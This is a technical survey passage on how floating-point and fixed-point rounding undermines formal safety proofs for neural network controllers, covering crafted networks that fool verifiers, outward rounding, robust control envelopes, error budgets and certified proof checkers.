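A bound proved over the real numbers can fail on the deployed controller because the controller rounds. For example, the network F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic. Suppose the controller rounds the output of ReLU(x+1) to the nearest 0.1 and the output of ReLU(x) to the nearest 0.01. At x = 0.06, it rounds 1.06 to 1.1 and returns 1.1 − 0.06 = 1.04. Rounding in the verifier can also produce a bound that is false for the exact network. If a network's true maximum is 1.04 and the verifier keeps one decimal place, it may report a maximum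 of 1.0.

A large slack or a coarse solver precision η can make a bound looser or harder to prove, but not false. Rounding to the nearest number can make a bound false because it may move the bound in either direction.

### Verified networks that break their guarantees

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such small errors matter for ordinary trained networks. They used MIPVerify, the MILP verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, to check that an image's class keeps the highest score in an image classifier under any small change to the image. This property is an output invariant, because it requires the difference between two scores to stay above 0 over a small box. They dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just prove the property, then searched the box for an image that the running network put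 in a different class.

Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found a violation in 82 of the 320 cases. The number of violations varied with the method, even though the weights and proofs were the same. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 violations, and each of the others for between 8 and 18. Jia and Rinard chose images at the very edge of what the verifier accepts, so these figures don't indicate how often a typical proof fails.

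Loose bounds gave the incomplete verifier CROWN some accidental protection. It confirmed the claim for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but for none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still mislead it with a network built for that purpose.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, studied networks designed to deceive a verifier. Their example uses numbers so large that rounding can erase a much smaller term. The solvers inside MIPVerify lost this term, while the network kept it because it added the numbers in a different order. All three solvers they tried wrongly declared the network safe at every setting tested. The error was as large as the network's entire output range, so a small safety margin would not have covered it. Zombori and colleagues propose changing the weights very slightly before verification as a defence, but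 they expect other attacks to get past it.

Szász and colleagues demonstrated that a bound that is correct for a network in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a computer. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the computer's operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. The certifier relies on an upper limit on how steeply the network's scores can change, and this limit is usually well above the true maximum. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of size 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search found none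 at the sizes people normally test, 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then altered the networks to make their rounding errors about a million times larger, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier's results barely changed, but the search now refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of its certificates for the three networks. Rounding is therefore probably a minor concern for a normally trained network that runs in single precision, but it is a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier or a controller that uses fewer digits.

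### Rounding outward and modelling the machine

The usual remedy inside a verifier is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the true value stays between them. In the one-decimal example, a maximum of 1.04 becomes 1.1, which is a looser but still valid upper bound. The solver iSAT3 used outward rounding for the cart-pole in 2015.

Few network verifiers round outward consistently, according to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026). Some round outward during bound propagation but pass difficult cases to a MILP solver that doesn't. The verifier PyRAT rounds outward on ordinary processors, but its graphics-card version depends on a library that offers no control over rounding. In preliminary tests, Tsao and Talbot found unsound results from several leading verifiers. They are developing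 a solver called JET that rounds outward on a graphics card.

Jia and Rinard considered running the MILP solver in exact arithmetic but expected this to be too slow. They also rejected proving a property for a slightly larger region than needed. Unless rounding is controlled, the verifier's error has no known limit, so nobody can know how much larger the region should be.

Outward rounding in the verifier still produces a bound on the exact network. To cover the deployed controller, the analysis must also model the machine, including its number format and the order of its operations. One way is to prove a separate limit ρ on the difference between the deployed controller F̃ and the exact network:

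|F̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ρ for every x in the region.

If F(x) ≤ u, then F̃(x) ≤ u + ρ. In the opening example, storing the first unit's output to the nearest 0.1 causes an error of at most 0.05, and storing the second's to the nearest 0.01 causes one of at most 0.005. So ρ = 0.055, and the controller's command never exceeds 1.055.

Murray's new certifier first checks that no number in the network can grow too large for the format, then bounds the rounding error over the whole region. It takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. In single precision it lost few valid certificates, except on one image set. In half precision, which keeps only about three digits, it certified nothing. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate, unproved program. The theory also assumes that the machine rounds every operation separately,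 so it doesn't yet cover chips that fuse several operations into one.

Another approach is to design the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting every neuron's output to multiples of a number s₀ and every weight to multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the machine's error on a sum is at most E, and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. With s₀ = s₁ = 0.1, for example, the multiples are 0.01 apart, so this removes any error below 0.005.

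A verifier can also model the machine's arithmetic directly. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) does this for networks on integer-only processors, using an MILP that follows the controller's computation bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a program and compares eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC made no mistakes but settled only 162 tasks. CBMC settled 371 correctly but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo declared false properties true in at least 10 tasks, so even verifiers that analyze the program itself can be unsound.

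### Envelopes with no room for error

A bound on the controller's error helps only if the safety argument can tolerate that error. VerSAILLE's safety argument depends on a control envelope. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert found in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) that some envelopes with valid safety proofs become unsafe under arbitrarily small errors in sensing or output.

Their simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall, and it can't reverse. The envelope allows any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, so in exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall. But at p = 0 the only safe speed is exactly 0, and the slightest forward error causes a collision. Stopping earlier only postpones this, because the same error can recur at every step.

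The robot must be able to back away from the wall. Suppose it can choose any speed from −V to V, and the actual speed differs from the chosen one by at most δ. At the wall, the chosen speed must be at most −δ to rule out forward motion, and at least −V + δ to keep the actual speed within its limit. A chosen speed can meet both conditions exactly when δ ≤ V/2.

The envelope for the plant with next state 2x + 0.5 − c, described earlier, has the same weakness. It keeps the state in [−0.5, 0.5] using commands in [0, 1], but at x = 0.5 only c = 1 keeps the state in that interval. A command of 0.99 leads to 0.51. From there even the best command leads to 0.52, and the excess over 0.5 continues to double at every step. The smaller interval [−0.4, 0.4] tolerates command errors of up to 0.1, because at x = 0.4 a command of 1 leads to 0.3. The largest controlled invariant set can be the wrong one to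 use for a real controller.

Teuber and colleagues define robustness using a game between two players, Angel and Demon. In each control cycle, Angel can distort the sensor reading within a stated limit. Demon then chooses a command that the envelope allows, Angel distorts that command within another limit, and the plant moves. The envelope is robust if Demon has a strategy that keeps the plant safe forever, whatever Angel does.

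Checking a formula about real numbers is enough to prove robustness. For every state in the inductive invariant and every allowed sensor error, some command must stay inside the envelope under every allowed output error. The network must pass a stricter test because it returns only one command for each reading, and that command must stay inside the envelope under every allowed error. The errors are extra variables with known limits, so verifiers for exact networks can check this condition.

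If the envelope isn't robust, no network can pass the second test. Checking the envelope first therefore shows whether it could be the cause of a failed proof. The formula can also fail for a robust envelope because the invariant includes states that the system never reaches.

The cruise control envelope from the VerSAILLE study failed because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. In the earlier example, that rate was 100 and the braking distance was 0.5. If an error reduces the rate to 99, the distance grows to 0.505, so a gap of exactly 0.5 is no longer safe. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope to allow for imprecise braking and proved the new version safe and robust. They then showed that the network from the earlier study satisfies it with errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration command.

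### Fixed-point controllers with a proved error

Many small processors and custom circuits use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. If the format keeps k bits after the point, dropping the remaining bits causes an error of less than 2⁻ᵏ, or about 0.004 for 8 bits. Using fewer bits can make the circuit smaller and faster, but increases the error.

Teuber and colleagues used Daisy, a tool that takes an error limit and chooses the number of bits for each variable so that the total error provably stays within that limit. For a simple robot controller, a uniform 32-bit version had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 clock cycles. The safety proof allowed an error of 0.25, so 17 bits or fewer per variable were enough, which reduced the time to 30 cycles.

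The table gives the results for the neural networks.

| Controller | Error limit | Proof for exact network | Proof with errors | Code generation | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 25⁻³ (0.000064) | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
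| Collision avoidance after "do not descend" | 25⁻³ (0.000064) | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

In the last three rows, the network chooses from a short list of actions, so a tiny error can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal. The proof has to show that the choice can change only in states where the alternative action is also safe.

Teuber and colleagues conclude that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead, but the first proof took more than four times as long. Choosing the number of bits for each variable individually also saved much less than it did for the robot. The first cruise controller needed 31 or 32 bits for every variable and ran no faster than a uniform 32-bit version.

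The error limit also has to cover imprecision in the engine and brakes. If rounding error reaches 1.0, as the limit given to Daisy allows, the proof leaves no margin for that imprecision. The proof also relies on the network verifier nnenum, which Zombori and colleagues describe as deliberately numerically unreliable for the sake of speed. The safety proof therefore allows for rounding in the controller but not in the verifier.

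*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) had already combined the two steps for guarantees over a limited time. Its tool, Nexus, computes reachable sets with an allowance for error in the controller. If these sets are safe, it generates fixed-point code whose error stays within the allowance. Of 12 benchmarks, Nexus proved safety and generated code for seven with an allowance of 0.001 and for eight with 0.00001. Errors build up from step to step in a reachable-set computation, unlike in an inductive proof, so a long time horizon may require a smaller allowance.

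### An error budget

An engineer can divide the margin in an inductive proof among the sources of error. For the loop whose next state is x + 0.5 − F(x), the region [−1, 1] has a margin of 0.5, because every exact next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

The earlier calculation with cells of width h and slack δ used h + δ of this margin. A rounding error ρ in the command moves the next state by at most ρ, and a disturbance of size w moves it by at most w. If the measured state is off by at most m, the command changes by at most m, because F never changes faster than its input. The region is therefore forward invariant if

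h + δ + m + ρ + w ≤ 0.5.

The following choice fits:

| Source of error | Share of the margin |
|---|---|
| Disturbance w | 0.15 |
| Measurement error m | 0.05 |
| Controller rounding ρ, from the opening example | 0.055 |
| Slack δ in the verifier's bounds | 0.1 |
| Cell width h, with 16 cells | 0.125 |
| Left over | 0.02 |

The engineer has least control over the first two rows, so it makes sense to measure them first. The rest of the budget can then go to cheaper hardware or easier proofs. Using eight cells instead of 16 would need another 0.125, but only 0.02 is left over. Reducing the slack to zero would free only 0.1, so the engineer would also have to store the first unit's output more precisely. The slack includes the verifier's own rounding error only if the verifier rounds outward; otherwise the table omits an error of unknown size.

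The shares add up this simply only for this plant, as with cell width and slack earlier. If the plant multiplied the command by 10, ρ alone would use 0.55, and the margin would need a separate calculation.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier is a large program, so it can contain ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors. Proving the whole program correct is nearly infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate, which is evidence that a much smaller program can use to check the verifier's answer.

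If the verifier finds a violation, the certificate is the input that causes it. If it proves there is none, the certificate is a record of case splits, with a short calculation for each case. To prove F(x) < 1.1 for the two-unit network on [−1, 1], the verifier must show that F(x) ≥ 1.1 has no solution there. ReLU(x+1) equals x+1 throughout this interval, so one split on ReLU(x) is enough.

- **ReLU(x) is off.** Then −x ≥ 0 and F(x) = x + 1, so a violation requires x − 0.1 ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives −0.1 ≥ 0, which is impossible.
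- **ReLU(x) is on.** Then F(x) = 1, so a violation requires 1 − 1.1 ≥ 0, which is also impossible.

In a larger network, the certificate lists a multiplier for each constraint, and the weighted sum of the constraints is a contradiction like −0.1 ≥ 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the splits and multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

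The verifier Marabou already produced certificates of this kind, but its own checker was an unproved C++ program that used rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker computes with exact numbers and confirms that every ReLU split matches a unit in the network and that every case ends in a contradiction.

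Desmartin and colleagues also used Imandra to prove that if the checker accepts a certificate, the original constraints have no solution. The proof shows that the two sides of each split cover every possibility and that a valid set of multipliers rules out any solution in its case. It doesn't show that the checker accepts every valid certificate, but soundness doesn't require this, since wrongly rejecting one would only leave a true result unconfirmed.

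The checker accepted all 456 certificates in the test. These came from a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLUs and robot navigation controllers with 32 ReLUs.

| Average time per query | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking the proof in Imandra took 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as finding it. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to their choice of data structures that are easy to reason about.

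The tests included only certificates smaller than 5 megabytes. Desmartin and colleagues also turned off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the Imandra proof doesn't cover them yet. These methods are important for larger networks. The soundness proof begins with the list of constraints, so an error in translating the network or the property into constraints could still go unnoticed. Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect the checker to the specification language Vehicle, which would help with proofs like the one in the vancomycin study, which had to accept Marabou's answer as an axiom.

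The certificate also applies only to the exact network. It proves that F(x) stays below 1.1 for the two-unit network, but the fixed-point controller from the opening example can differ from F by up to 0.055. The limit for the controller's command is therefore 1.155, and the argument about the plant has to use that number.
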